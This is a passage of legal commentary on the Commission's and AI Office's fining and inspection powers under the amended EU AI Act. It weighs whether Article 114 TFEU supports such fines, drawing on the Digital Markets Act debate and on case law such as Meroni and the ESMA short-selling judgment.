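The power to inspect could also affect cases about models. Articles 88 to 94 don't allow the Commission to enter a model developer's offices, but it can now enter them to investigate the developer's chatbot. Article 75a limits the use of information from an inspection to "the purpose of this Regulation", and the model rules are part of that regulation. Evidence from an inspection about ChatGPT could therefore arguably support a fine over GPT-4. OpenAI would have a good objection if the model had been the real target, because the AI Office must tell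 the company the subject and purpose of the inspection.

### From preliminary findings to a fine

A company can try to end the proceedings by offering commitments. Article 75b allows the AI Office to make these binding and close the case. The Office can reopen it if the facts change, the company breaks its commitments or the company gave misleading information. Unlike the equivalent procedure for models, this procedure is open to any company under the AI Office's supervision and covers any breach. Austria wanted to delete it because EU product safety law has no such procedure and requires companies to correct the problem.

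Before adopting a decision that a company has broken the Act, the AI Office sends the company its preliminary findings and explains the measures it is considering. In the decision, it can order the company to comply within a reasonable period and impose a fine up to the ceilings in Article 99, which also governs national fines. If the AI Office finds no grounds for such a decision, it must formally close the case.

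Article 75c gives the AI Office wider grounds for fines than Article 99 automatically gives national authorities. The 3% ceiling in Article 99(4) applies to a list of duties. For companies under the AI Office, the same ceiling applies to a breach of any applicable provision, "including those not listed in Article 99(4)". The duty to support staff in learning about AI, for example, is not on the list. OpenAI could be fined up to 3% of turnover for neglecting this duty in connection with ChatGPT, while the penalty for an independent software company would depend on national law.

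Under this wording, the ban on certain AI practices is also an "applicable provision", so a company accused of a prohibited practice could argue that its fine is capped at 3% instead of 7%. The argument is weak because Article 75c also refers to Article 99(3), which sets the 7% ceiling, and that reference would otherwise serve no purpose.

The AI Office can impose daily penalties to make a company submit to an investigation or inspection, answer a binding request, correct a problem, honour its commitments or obey a decision. For each day, the limit is 5% of "average daily income or worldwide annual turnover", based on the company's previous financial year. The sensible reading is 5% of average *daily* turnover:

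maximum daily penalty = 5% × (annual turnover ÷ 365)

A company with an annual turnover of €40 million would pay at most about €5,500 a day. For Alphabet, with a turnover of over €300 billion, the limit would exceed €41 million a day. If the limit were 5% of *annual* turnover, the smaller company could owe €2 million a day, which would add up to a full year's turnover in 20 days. That would be hard to reconcile with the requirement that daily penalties be proportionate.

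In cases of non-compliance, the AI Office can recover all its supervision and enforcement costs, including staff costs, on top of any penalty. The law does not cap this amount. The fines go into the EU budget.

The EU courts can cancel, reduce or increase fines and daily penalties. The AI Office has five years from the breach, or from the end of a continuing breach, to impose them, and another five years to enforce a final decision. It must publish its decisions on commitments, breaches and penalties, with the companies' names but without their confidential information.

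### How the fining power came to be in the Act

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal behind the amendment, would have left most of these rules to be settled later. It required the Commission to adopt an implementing act defining the AI Office's enforcement powers, including its ability to impose fines. Article 99 would have supplied the ceilings and conditions, but the Commission would have written most of the rules for its own power to fine companies, without a vote in Parliament.

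The European Commission proposed the amendments without an impact assessment, on the grounds that they were "technical in nature". That description is hard to accept, because they transfer investigatory and fining powers from national authorities to the Commission. Sweden commented that some of the new articles would normally require a careful impact assessment, especially where they affected national authorities.

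By February 2026, the Council's draft contained articles on investigations, commitments, fines and daily penalties. But it also kept an implementing act to "further define" the AI Office's powers, including its ability to impose penalties. Several governments commented on this arrangement to the Council of the European Union:

- Estonia argued that investigatory powers, penalties and judicial authorisation were essential elements that the legislators had to decide themselves, leaving only technical or procedural details to the Commission.
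- The Netherlands agreed that the law itself should primarily define the power to impose penalties.
- Germany leaned the other way, asking whether all the new provisions were needed and whether leaving them out of the Act would allow more flexibility.
- France reserved its position on all the articles concerned.

Estonia cited Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which governs delegated acts, although the draft provided for an implementing act. The error doesn't affect its argument, because the same limit applies to implementing acts. In its comments, Belgium also mentioned an analysis by the Council Legal Service, but in connection with a proposed ban on AI-generated intimate images, not fines.

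A&O Shearman reported in April 2026 that, despite the objections, both Parliament and the Council entered the final negotiations wanting to let the Commission define these powers, including fines, in an implementing act. The law adopted in July contains no such provision. It sets out the fining power in Article 75c and leaves the Commission to specify access to the file, disclosure of evidence and the details of limitation periods.

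The outcome is close to what Estonia and the Netherlands wanted, although this doesn't prove that their comments caused the change. It also removes one of the better arguments against a future fine, namely that the Commission gave itself this power. A company can still dispute whether the treaties allow the legislators to give the Commission that power.

### The three tiers of fines

Article 99 sets three ceilings on fines for breaches involving AI systems. Each ceiling is either a fixed amount or a percentage of worldwide annual turnover. The higher of the two applies to large companies, and the lower applies to small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which broadly have fewer than 250 staff and a turnover of up to €50 million.

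The 2026 amendment extended part of this relief to small mid-caps, which are companies that are too large to count as SMEs but have fewer than 750 staff and, broadly, a turnover of up to €150 million.

| Breach | Percentage and amount | Large company | Small mid-cap | SME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | 7% or €35 million | Higher | Higher | Lower |
| Other listed duties, including transparency | 3% or €15 million | Higher | Lower | Lower |
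| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to authorities | 1% or €7.5 million | Higher | Lower | Lower |

The European Commission had proposed relief for small mid-caps in all three tiers. Belgium opposed any relief for them in Article 99, since it wanted to limit their privileges to simpler paperwork. Under the compromise, a company's maximum fine can rise sharply when it outgrows SME status. An SME with a turnover of €50 million faces a maximum fine of €3.5 million for a prohibited practice. If it grows into a small mid-cap with a turnover of €60 million, its maximum rises to €35 million.

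The AI Office applies these ceilings to the systems it supervises. For other systems, each member state must adopt its own penalty rules within the same ceilings. National authorities usually impose the fines, but Article 99 allows countries to let their courts do so, as Denmark did in the data protection case against ILVA. Member states may also use warnings and non-monetary measures.

Article 99 doesn't set a maximum fine for every breach of the Act. France feared that companies would treat duties the article doesn't list as unenforceable, and asked for a clarification that countries could set fines for them. The amended article requires penalties for "any infringement" and expressly mentions administrative fines. It still sets no EU maximum for national fines on the unlisted duties, so these fines could vary considerably between countries.

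Many of the duties that these fines enforce don't apply yet. The amendment postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. By early December 2026 the AI Office could act mainly on prohibited practices and transparency duties, such as marking AI-generated content.

Some of these rules began to apply only on 2 December 2026, when bans took effect on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The bans apply to general-purpose image generators if such output is reasonably foreseeable and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Providers of generative systems already on the market before August also had until that day to start marking the systems' output.

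### One small firm, two ceilings

The relief for small firms applies when the Commission fines an SME over an AI system, but not when it fines one over a general-purpose AI model.

Consider an independent firm with 150 staff and a turnover of €40 million that develops a general-purpose model and sells a chatbot built on it. The AI Office supervises both. The firm's maximum fine depends on which set of rules it breaks:

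| Breach | Calculation | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to publish the model's training summary | Higher of €1.2 million and €15 million | €15 million |
| Giving misleading information about the model | Higher of €1.2 million and €15 million | €15 million |
| Failing to mark the chatbot's output as AI-generated | Lower of €1.2 million and €15 million | €1.2 million |
| Giving misleading information about the chatbot | Lower of €0.4 million and €7.5 million | €0.4 million |
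| Selling a chatbot that breaches a prohibition | Lower of €2.8 million and €35 million | €2.8 million |

On paper, the firm risks a fine over five times as large for failing to publish a summary of its training data as for selling a prohibited system. This difference doesn't match any sensible ranking of harms. Even if proportionality keeps the actual fine far lower, the firm has no fixed limit to rely on when budgeting or seeking investment.

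The legislators could have corrected this in 2026. The Netherlands told the Council of the European Union that Article 101 should have the same limits that the Act imposes on national authorities, but the final amendment left Article 101 unchanged.

### What national authorities still do, and whether they are ready

National authorities still supervise most companies that build products on someone else's model, most businesses that use AI systems, and the sectors excluded from the AI Office's remit. They must also help the AI Office with its cases. For example, a national authority may carry out an inspection for the AI Office under national law. If the AI Office needs access to a public body's data or AI system, the national authority must assist it.

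Sweden worried that such requests would disrupt national authorities' own work and asked for a right to refuse them in defined circumstances. Article 75 contains no such right. It requires national authorities to cooperate actively and provide the necessary assistance.

The AI Office must also notify national authorities before it restricts a system on their market or withdraws it. Providers of high-risk systems under its supervision will report serious incidents to the AI Office, which must promptly pass the relevant information to the authority in the country where the provider or its representative is based.

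Member states were supposed to have authorities and penalty rules in place by August 2025. Many missed the deadline, and the Commission's list of national contact points was still mostly empty in March 2026. Comments from that time suggest that some governments expected to remain late. Germany had proposed either extending the deadline for national supervisory structures or having the Commission wait before taking late countries to court, and Ireland wanted the idea considered further. The final law did not extend the deadline, but recital 40 lists the delay in setting up national authorities as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

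Companies therefore face very different risks for the same conduct. The Commission can already fine OpenAI if ChatGPT breaches the transparency rules. A company that builds a rival chatbot on a licensed model may face little immediate risk if its national authority or penalty rules are not in place.

The Commission is also short of staff. It estimated in 2025 that the new tasks would require 53 full-time posts, 15 of which it could fill by moving existing staff. That leaves 38, the number of extra posts it has requested for 2027. The Netherlands expected the workload to keep growing, because smaller organisations would increasingly be able to develop their own general-purpose models, and the AI Office would then supervise the systems they built on those models.

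### Who can fine whom

| Company or body | Who can fine it under the AI Act | Rules and highest ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of a general-purpose model, for breaching the model rules | Commission | Article 101: 3% or €15 million |
| The same developer, for a system built on its own model | Commission, unless an exception applies | Articles 75c and 99: 7% or €35 million |
| Provider of a system on a very large online platform or search engine | Commission | Articles 75c and 99: 7% or €35 million |
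| Company that builds a system on another company's model | National authority or court, unless the system is on a very large platform | Article 99 and national law: 7% or €35 million |
| Business that uses a system from an unrelated provider | National authority or court | Article 99 and national law: 7% or €35 million |
| EU institution or agency | European Data Protection Supervisor | Article 100: €1.5 million |

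For private companies, the table shows the ceilings for large firms. It covers only fines under the AI Act, and a company may also face fines under other laws. Under recital 32, authorities should take earlier fines for the same conduct into account.

If a national authority suspects a breach by a company under the AI Office's exclusive supervision, it can't fine the company itself, but it can send the AI Office a reasoned request that names the company, describes the facts and identifies the provisions concerned. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request and reply within four months, saying whether it intends to use its powers and, if not, why. There is no deadline for finishing an investigation.

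The Netherlands had warned that national authorities would be powerless if the AI Office chose not to act. The four-month rule guarantees them an answer, but it does not allow them to take over the case if the AI Office refuses their request. They must also send the request through their country's single contact point, so authorities in a country that has not appointed one have no proper channel.

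## The Digital Markets Act and the legal basis for Commission fines

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) gives the Commission a fining power much like the one in the AI Act. It imposes duties on "gatekeepers", the very large companies that run services such as app stores, search engines and social networks, and allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. The Commission first used this power in April 2025, when it fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million. Like the AI Act, the DMA rests on Article 114. Lawyers were disputing that legal basis before the Commission proposed the DMA, and an AI developer facing a fine would probably use the same arguments.

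### What Article 114 requires

Article 114 lets the European Parliament and the Council "approximate" national laws (bring them closer together) if the aim is the "establishment and functioning of the internal market". The Court of Justice set the outer limit of this power in *Tobacco Advertising* (C-376/98, 2000), when it annulled a directive, challenged by Germany, that banned most tobacco advertising and sponsorship. As CVCE's *The principle of conferral of competences* summarises the ruling, reading the article as "a general power to regulate the internal market" would contradict both its wording and the principle of conferral.

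A law based on Article 114 therefore needs a genuine link to the internal market. It must remove obstacles to trade, or appreciable distortions of competition, that arise from differences between national laws. The legislators can also act before an obstacle exists if the obstacle is likely and the law is designed to prevent it. In *Inuit* (C-398/13 P, 2015), a dispute over the EU's ban on seal products, the Court made this easier to show by holding that the preamble need only describe the general situation, without identifying the countries whose rules diverge.

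Once a law has the required link to the internal market, it may pursue other aims too. Article 114 requires Commission proposals on health, safety and consumer protection to start from a high level of protection. In 2006 the Court upheld a narrower tobacco advertising directive (C-380/03), although protecting public health was plainly one of its purposes.

### Article 103 and Article 352

Competition fines have a more explicit basis. Article 103 allows the Council to adopt rules that give effect to the EU's bans on cartels and abuse of a dominant position, and it expressly mentions "fines and periodic penalty payments". The Commission's power to fine a cartel therefore does not have to be inferred from a general phrase about the internal market.

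Article 103 could not support the AI Act, because it covers only rules that give effect to the bans on anticompetitive agreements and abuse of a dominant position. A developer that fails to publish a training summary breaches neither ban. Article 103 also gives Parliament a smaller role, since the Council must consult Parliament but need not follow its opinion.

The other possible legal basis is Article 352, which lets the EU pursue a treaty objective where the treaties provide no specific power. Alfonso Lamadrid de Pablo, a competition lawyer, pointed out in Chillin'Competition's *The Key to Understand the Digital Markets Act* (2020) that the EU used the article's predecessor for the merger regulation. But Article 352 requires every government to agree, and Parliament can only approve or reject the text. Under Article 114, Parliament is a full co-legislator and no single government has a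 veto. If the Court held that Article 114 could not support Commission fines on AI developers, the EU might need every government's agreement to restore them.

### The critics' case against the Digital Markets Act

Lamadrid and his colleague Nieves Bayón Fernández published an early critique of the DMA in April 2021, while it was still a proposal. Lamadrid summarised it in Chillin'Competition's *Why The Proposed DMA Might be Illegal Under Article 114 TFEU* (2021). *Questioning the Digital Markets Act's Legality* (Schrepel and de Boiscuillé, 2026) extended the argument, drawing on the first two years of enforcement.

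Schrepel and de Boiscuillé first explain how the Court chooses between treaty articles. It identifies a law's "centre of gravity" from the law's aims and content, not from the label the legislators chose. A law that harmonises national rules only incidentally can't rest on Article 114. If a more specific treaty article covers the law's main purpose, the legislators must use it.

They then argue that the DMA is in substance competition law. In March 2024 the Commission fined Apple €1.84 billion under competition law for stopping music-streaming services from telling users about cheaper subscriptions outside the App Store. The €500 million DMA fine of April 2025 concerned the same kind of restriction across the whole App Store. If the DMA mainly regulates market power, its legal basis should be among the competition articles. But in their view Article 103 can't support it either, because the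 DMA prohibits conduct in advance without proof of harm to competition. They conclude that the treaties contain no express power to adopt such a law and that Article 114 can't be used instead.

This step has two difficulties. First, the evidence comes largely from enforcement after 2022, whereas the EU courts normally judge a law's validity by the facts and law at the time of its adoption. Second, Article 114 already supports telecoms rules that impose competition-like duties on powerful operators. Schrepel and de Boiscuillé acknowledge this precedent but distinguish it because national regulators apply those rules and the EU intends to phase them out. Those differences may affect whether the DMA is proportionate, but they don't explain why rules about market power can harmonise telecoms markets but not app stores.

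The next step is to show a risk that national laws would diverge. By the time the EU adopted the DMA, Germany had changed its competition act to give its competition authority special powers over the largest digital companies, Belgium had changed its rules on economic dependence, and Greece was considering legislation. Schrepel and de Boiscuillé doubt that this was enough to show such a risk. They compare it with *Swedish Match* (C-210/03, 2004), on a ban on tobacco for oral use, where two countries had banned the product and a third had passed a law to do so. This objection is probably the weakest part of their critique, because the Court found those facts sufficient but did not make them a minimum, and *Inuit* later confirmed that the legislators need not establish how many countries are involved.

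The critics also argue that the DMA leaves in place the differences between national laws that a harmonising law should reduce, and this argument is harder to answer. Article 1(5) forbids member states from imposing further duties on gatekeepers to keep markets fair and contestable, but Article 1(6) preserves much of national competition law. Lamadrid and Bayón observed that the DMA proposal would have removed none of the sources of fragmentation that the Commission had cited to justify it. France, Germany and the Netherlands openly wanted to keep enforcing national rules against gatekeepers. EPICENTER's *Digital Markets Act* (2024), from a network of free-market think tanks, predicted that almost every country would soon have its own version of the DMA.

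The examples of parallel enforcement that Schrepel and de Boiscuillé give so far come from only two countries. Italy's competition authority used consumer law to obtain commitments from Google on the wording and design of a consent prompt that Google had introduced to comply with the DMA. Germany's competition authority obtained commitments on Google's use of data across more than 25 services outside the DMA's list, and in February 2026 it prohibited Amazon from using certain price controls. These cases show that a gatekeeper can't satisfy every authority just by complying with the DMA.

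How much this matters depends on how widely Article 1(5) applies. Frederick Göhsl, replying to Lamadrid on Chillin'Competition, suggested that a strict reading would rule out some national laws, possibly including the German one, and so give the DMA a real harmonising effect. Lamadrid answered that the German rules could formally apply to companies other than gatekeepers and would therefore escape the ban. Schrepel and de Boiscuillé argue that the DMA has no mechanism to pre-empt national initiatives, which is not entirely consistent with their later recommendation that the Commission sue member states whose measures breach Article 1(5).

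None of these steps is about fines. If the critics are right that the DMA's duties are invalid, the fines for breaching them are invalid too, but valid duties wouldn't by themselves show that Article 114 allows the Commission to punish companies. The International Center for Law & Economics (2022) described the DMA's centralised enforcement as a feature of its institutional design, not as a separate legal flaw. A model developer could therefore accept every duty in the AI Act as valid harmonisation and still dispute the Commission's power to fine it.

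### The judgments that support central powers

In *Federal Republic of Germany v Commission of the European Communities* (1992) (C-240/90), the Court confirmed that the EU may provide for penalties in its farm policy. Under the disputed rules, farmers who made false claims for certain subsidies could lose a year's payments or owe a surcharge, normally 30% of the sum wrongly paid. Germany challenged both penalties. It accepted that the EU could impose surcharges but disputed that the Commission could, and it argued that the EU had no power to exclude farmers from payments. One of its arguments against exclusion was that the forerunner of Article 103 mentioned only fines and periodic penalty payments, so EU law could not authorise anything else.

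The Court disagreed. The articles on farm policy did not mention such penalties, but they allowed measures necessary to achieve the policy's objectives, and penalties were necessary to combat fraud. The Court added that leaving penalties to each country would prevent uniform treatment of fraudsters. This reasoning is confined to farm policy, but it helps the Commission because the Court treated penalties as part of an effective policy even though the articles did not expressly mention them.

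But national authorities imposed the penalties on farmers. The Court relied on this fact to dismiss Germany's argument, holding that the forerunner of Article 103 concerned only penalties "determined and imposed directly by the Community institutions". A model developer could use that passage to argue that, because the treaties expressly provide for direct fines in competition law, Article 114 does not authorise them without mentioning them.

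Article 261 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union considerably weakens the argument from silence, although it doesn't identify the treaty article that authorises a particular fine. It lets EU regulations, including those adopted jointly by Parliament and the Council, give the Court unlimited jurisdiction over the penalties they contain. The Council alone adopts competition regulations under Article 103. The reference to joint regulations would therefore make little sense if only competition law allowed direct penalties, especially since the 1992 judgment read the predecessor of Article 261 as concerning only penalties imposed directly by EU institutions.

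*Germany v Council* (C-359/92, 1994) was closer to the AI Act because it concerned product safety and the forerunner of Article 114. Riga Graduate School of Law's course materials, *Consumer Protection in the EU* (2005), reproduce the judgment. A directive allowed the Commission to order temporary measures against a dangerous consumer product when member states disagreed about how to deal with it. Germany objected that the power to approximate laws did not include applying them to individual cases in place of national authorities.

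The Court held that general rules may not be enough to keep the market unified. If one country bans a product and another allows it, the product can't move freely, even if both apply the same safety standard. The power to approximate laws therefore included "if necessary, individual measures concerning those products". Germany also argued that the Commission could sue countries that failed to act. The Court replied that suing would be slower and could not force a country to adopt a specific measure.

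The safeguards in that directive were much stronger than those in Article 101. The Commission could act only in an emergency, at the request of at least one member state, and normally with the approval of a committee of national representatives. Its decisions initially lasted up to three months and bound only member states, which then had to act against the trader. The Court mentioned the close cooperation with member states in its reasoning, so a developer could fairly argue that the judgment doesn't cover a Commission that acts alone against a company.

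The Court partly closed this gap in *United Kingdom v European Parliament and Council* (2006) (C-217/04), which concerned the creation of ENISA, the EU's network security agency. The United Kingdom proposed a strict test, under which a law counts as harmonisation only if the member states could achieve the same result by each passing identical laws. Setting up an EU agency would fail that test, and a single EU-wide fine might fail it too.

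The Court did not adopt the test. It held that nothing in the forerunner of Article 114 requires measures to be addressed only to member states, and confirmed that the legislators may choose the method of harmonisation, "in particular in fields with complex technical features". It had set out this discretion a few months earlier in another case named *United Kingdom v European Parliament and Council* (2005), on smoke flavourings in food. In the ENISA case it accepted that, because the technology was changing fast, national practices could be expected to diverge. This would also be a natural argument for the AI Act.

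ENISA only gave advice. The Court referred to "non-binding supporting and framework measures" and required the agency's tasks to be closely linked to the laws being harmonised. Investigating breaches of the AI Act is clearly linked to that law, but a fine of several million euros is not a supporting measure. In its 2014 short-selling judgment, the Court went further and accepted binding decisions against private firms under Article 114, though these came from an agency and were not fines.

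### Fines on car manufacturers

The EU's vehicle type-approval law, Regulation (EU) 2018/858, is the best legislative precedent. It rests on Article 114 and sets the safety and environmental requirements that vehicles must meet before sale. The EU adopted it after Volkswagen used software to cheat emissions tests and national authorities were slow to respond.

Article 85 of the regulation allows the Commission to fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 for each non-compliant vehicle, so a manufacturer that sold 100,000 such vehicles could face a fine of up to €3 billion. The Commission's power to fine companies directly therefore extends beyond competition law and digital platforms. Cars, like AI models, are products that companies sell across the EU under common technical rules.

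The Commission's role is more limited under the vehicle regulation. National authorities remain responsible for approving and checking vehicles, and the Commission can fine a manufacturer only when it also decides on corrective or restrictive measures at EU level. It can't add a fine to a national penalty for the same infringement. For general-purpose models, the AI Act excludes national enforcement, and Article 101 allows the Commission to impose a fine without an earlier corrective measure.

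The precedent also has limited authority because the EU courts have not ruled on whether Article 114 supports the vehicle fines. The Court has long held that legislative practice can't override the treaties, so repeated use of a legal basis doesn't make it valid. The precedent does show that governments and Parliament had accepted direct fines under Article 114 several years before the AI Act.

| Precedent | Legal basis | Who acts | Against whom | Measure |
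|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Germany v Commission* (1992) | Farm policy | National authorities | Farmers | Penalties |
| *Germany v Council* (1994) | Forerunner of Article 114 | Commission | Member states | Temporary product measures |
| ENISA case (2006) | Forerunner of Article 114 | EU agency | Authorities and companies | Non-binding advice |
| Regulation 2018/858 | Article 114 | Commission | Manufacturers | Fines |
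| AI Act, Article 101 | Article 114 | Commission | Model developers | Fines |

The Court has approved penalties, individual decisions and measures that reach beyond member states, but in separate cases. It would have to combine those rulings to uphold a fine on an AI developer.

### The same objections applied to the AI Act

The objection that the DMA is competition law in disguise doesn't apply to the AI Act. The AI Act's duties concern documentation, copyright, transparency and safety, and they apply to small developers as well as dominant ones. The related objection, that the DMA replaces the treaties' idea of undistorted competition with a new idea of fairness, doesn't apply to the AI Act either.

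A different version of the centre-of-gravity argument does apply, because the AI Act's real purpose might be to protect safety and fundamental rights. Marušić's *The Role of Article 114 TFEU in Balancing Fundamental Rights* (2025) presents both sides. The Act aims to prevent diverging national AI rules, which makes Article 114 a strong basis. But it also concerns privacy, non-discrimination and freedom of expression, and *Tobacco Advertising* suggests that market harmonisation can't be a mere by-product of protecting such rights.

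Model developers can press this objection most strongly against the duties on systemic risk. Assessing whether a model might escape human control looks more like a matter of public security than of trade, whereas a rule that OpenAI must give technical information to companies building on its models has an obvious connection to trade. But product safety law has combined market access with protection from harm for decades, and the Court accepted that combination in *Germany v Council*. A developer would therefore struggle to explain why the EU may harmonise the safety of toys and cars but not of AI models.

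The argument about speculative divergence has some force against the model rules. Recital 3 of the Act, which Marušić quotes, records that certain countries had "already explored the adoption of national rules", but it refers to AI systems. A developer could point out that it contains no evidence of competing national laws on general-purpose models. The legislators added the model chapter during negotiations, so the Commission's original impact assessment could not have supplied that evidence.

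That probably isn't enough to invalidate the rules. *Inuit* requires only a general description of the problem, and the ENISA judgment allows the legislators to anticipate differences where technology changes quickly. The rules on models and systems are also connected, because a company that builds a product on GPT-4 can't describe the product's risks properly without information from OpenAI. If one country required OpenAI to provide that information and another did not, the difference would affect products sold in both.

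The complaint that the DMA leaves national enforcement standing applies much less to the AI Act. Under Article 88, only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models, so a developer doesn't have to satisfy 27 AI regulators. Other EU and national laws still apply, including privacy law, but they don't create a second, national version of the same duties. According to Thomas Höppner, another commentator on Chillin'Competition, Lamadrid and Bayón had proposed, among other changes, that only the Commission enforce the DMA. Lamadrid questioned whether Höppner's summary of their proposals was fair, but did not dispute that point. Centralisation may strengthen the AI Act's claim to harmonisation, though it also creates the separate problem of Commission fines.

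### Why Article 16 doesn't help

The AI Act has a second legal basis, Article 16 of the same treaty, which allows the EU to make rules on personal data. Recital 3 of the Act limits its role to restrictions on certain uses of AI in law enforcement, such as identifying people by their faces in public places. Article 16 doesn't cover a developer's duty to test a model or publish a training summary, so the Commission can't rely on it if Article 114 is an inadequate basis for those duties.

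Article 16 would be an awkward basis for Commission fines because it requires independent authorities to supervise compliance with data protection rules. Article 114 contains no such requirement. If the fines depended on Article 16, Austria's complaint that the AI Office is not independent from political functions would become an argument under the treaty.

### Subsidiarity and the exclusion of national authorities

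Even where the EU has a legal basis, it must respect subsidiarity. Under Article 5(3) of the Treaty on European Union, in areas where it shares power with member states, such as the internal market, the EU may act only if they can't sufficiently achieve the objective themselves and it can do so better. Proportionality, a separate principle, limits how far its action may go. Member states normally apply EU law, so a developer could argue that the EU was justified in setting common rules but not in taking enforcement away from national authorities.

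The Commission can convincingly defend central supervision of models because a developer usually offers the same model throughout the EU, so its risks cross borders. Suppose a model can help users carry out cyberattacks. If a French authority ordered its withdrawal while a Dutch authority accepted an extra safety filter, the market would split. The Court relied on this danger when it upheld the Commission's powers in *Germany v Council*. Dividing the supervision of a few highly technical companies between 27 authorities would also waste scarce expertise.

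The treaty allows exceptions to national enforcement. Article 291(2) requires EU laws to confer implementing powers on the Commission, or in special cases the Council, where uniform conditions for implementing those laws are needed. In *Commission v Council* (16/88, 1989), the Court held that implementing a law includes applying it to specific cases through individual decisions. This supports reading Articles 114 and 291 together, so that Article 114 authorises the common rules and Article 291 provides the basis for the Commission to apply them. It remains contested whether applying a rule includes punishing a company for breaking it.

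The 2026 amendment is harder to defend because it moved supervision of some AI systems from national authorities to the Commission but left others with the national authorities. A developer could ask why national authorities can supervise an independent company's job-screening tool but not an identical one from OpenAI. The Commission's existing work on the underlying model is a sensible administrative reason for the difference, but it is less compelling than the need to avoid 27 national decisions about one model.

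The lack of an impact assessment further weakens the case for the amendment, but the Court is unlikely to annul it for that reason. In a challenge to the EU's firearms directive (C-482/17, 2019), the Court accepted that legislators may proceed without an impact assessment if they have enough other information. The Court has never annulled an EU law for breaching subsidiarity, and it gives legislators wide discretion on complex economic and technical questions. A developer would do better to challenge Article 114 as the basis for the Commission's power to fine than to rely mainly on subsidiarity.

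The Court would probably uphold Article 101. The model rules have a stronger harmonising effect than the DMA, the *Germany v Council* reasoning fits a product sold across the EU, and Article 261 suggests that direct penalties can exist outside competition law. The 2026 power over AI systems rests on the same article but is somewhat more vulnerable, because the Commission has less reason to exclude national authorities.

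### Where a court could settle the question

The deadline for a direct action against the DMA has passed. Schrepel and de Boiscuillé think a challenge would most plausibly reach the Court of Justice through a national court that asks it for a ruling. A fined gatekeeper has a more direct route through Article 277, as a fined AI developer would.

Apple challenged its DMA fine in the General Court in July 2025. Its case could in principle dispute the DMA's legal basis, but a company can also contest a fine on narrower grounds, such as the Commission's interpretation of a duty or the size of the penalty. Schrepel and de Boiscuillé identify no pending case that directly disputes the use of Article 114. Challenges to fines under the Digital Services Act, which also rests on Article 114, could bring the issue before the courts sooner than challenges under the AI Act.

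A ruling against the DMA would not automatically invalidate the AI Act. If the Court held that the DMA was in substance competition law, AI fines would be largely unaffected. If it held that Article 114 TFEU can never authorise the Commission to fine a company, Article 101 of the AI Act would be very unlikely to survive. The duties on model developers might remain valid, but the Commission would have no fines to enforce them, and Article 88 of the Act would still prevent national authorities from taking over enforcement.

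## The European Securities and Markets Authority: can an agency hold the power?

The EU could move the power to fine model developers from the Commission to an agency, a separate body with its own staff and legal personality. It has already given an agency the power to fine in parts of finance. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) supervises credit rating agencies, the firms that grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, and fines them without going through the Commission or a national regulator.

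Giving the power to an agency could address Austria's complaint that the AI Office isn't independent from political functions. It would not remove the doubt about whether Article 114 can support a direct fine, because the law on credit rating agencies rests on that article too. If the Court of Justice held that it never can, ESMA's fines on rating agencies would be as vulnerable as the Commission's fines on model developers. Since *Meroni* (9/56, 1958), the Court has also restricted how much discretion such bodies may hold, a limit that doesn't apply to the Commission.

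### What the Court struck down in Meroni

The case arose in the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU. Scrap iron was in short supply, and imported scrap cost more than Community scrap. To stop the internal price from rising to the import price, the Community's executive, the High Authority, made all steel companies share the extra cost. Two bodies in Brussels, set up under private law, ran the scheme and fixed the rate each company paid. When the Italian steel firm Meroni didn't pay, the High Authority issued two enforceable decisions demanding the money, and Meroni challenged both.

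*Meroni Behind the Scenes* (Patrin, 2021) reconstructs the dispute from the Court's newly opened archives. Meroni complained that large Italian steel companies dominated the Brussels bodies and that the scheme was ruining smaller firms. In Meroni's view, its biggest competitors were deciding how much it owed, even though setting the rate may look like a technical calculation. The High Authority at first replied that it wasn't responsible for what the Brussels bodies decided, which would have left Meroni with a bill and nobody to hold accountable for it.

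The Court annulled both decisions. The High Authority had to give reasons for its decisions and defend them in court, so it could not hand its powers to bodies that were free from those duties. The Court then went further than Meroni had asked and considered whether the High Authority could delegate such powers at all. It held that an institution may delegate "clearly defined executive powers" if a court can strictly review their use against objective criteria, but not a discretion so wide that the other body ends up making economic policy. The High Authority had kept a right to refuse approval of the Brussels bodies' decisions, but the Court considered this too weak for it to retain responsibility for them.

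The Court based this rule on the balance of powers between the institutions, which it treated as a guarantee for companies. A company can therefore rely on *Meroni* to challenge a decision addressed to it. The rule became awkward from the 1990s, when the EU began creating many agencies. Patrin describes a long academic dispute over whether *Meroni*, a judgment about private bodies, applied to public agencies, some of which already seemed to have more power than it allowed. The Court did little to settle the dispute until 2014.

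### How the short-selling judgment relaxed the rule

Short sellers sell shares they don't own, hoping to buy them more cheaply later. After the financial crisis, the EU gave ESMA an emergency power to restrict or ban the practice. The United Kingdom asked the Court to annul this power (C-270/12), arguing that it gave ESMA very wide political discretion and that Article 114 was the wrong legal basis. Advocate General Jääskinen, who advised the Court on the case, also recommended annulment. In his view, the power went beyond what the EU could adopt as a harmonising measure (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Advocate General’s Opinion in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Council & Parliament*, 2013).

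The Court upheld the power in January 2014. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (2014) lists the conditions that limited ESMA's discretion:

- ESMA could act only against a threat to financial markets or financial stability with cross-border implications.
- National authorities must have failed to act, or their measures must have proved inadequate.
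- ESMA had to consider specified effects, such as a loss of liquidity (the ease of buying and selling).
- It had to consult the European Systemic Risk Board, an EU body that monitors threats to the financial system, and notify the national authorities.
- It had to review each measure at least every three months, so no measure could be permanent.
- The Commission could define in more detail the events and threats that would justify action.

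Together, these conditions left ESMA with powers that were "precisely delineated and amenable to judicial review". The Court also distinguished ESMA, which the EU legislature created, from the Brussels scrap bodies, which existed under private law (European Law Blog, *The legal limits to ‘agencification’ in the EU*, 2014). *Romano* (98/80, 1981) had seemed to prevent bodies such as ESMA from adopting acts with the force of law (Sven Giegold, *Assessment ECJ Case C-270/12 and relevance for the SRM*, 2014), but the Court pointed out that the treaties now expressly allow agencies to adopt measures of general application.

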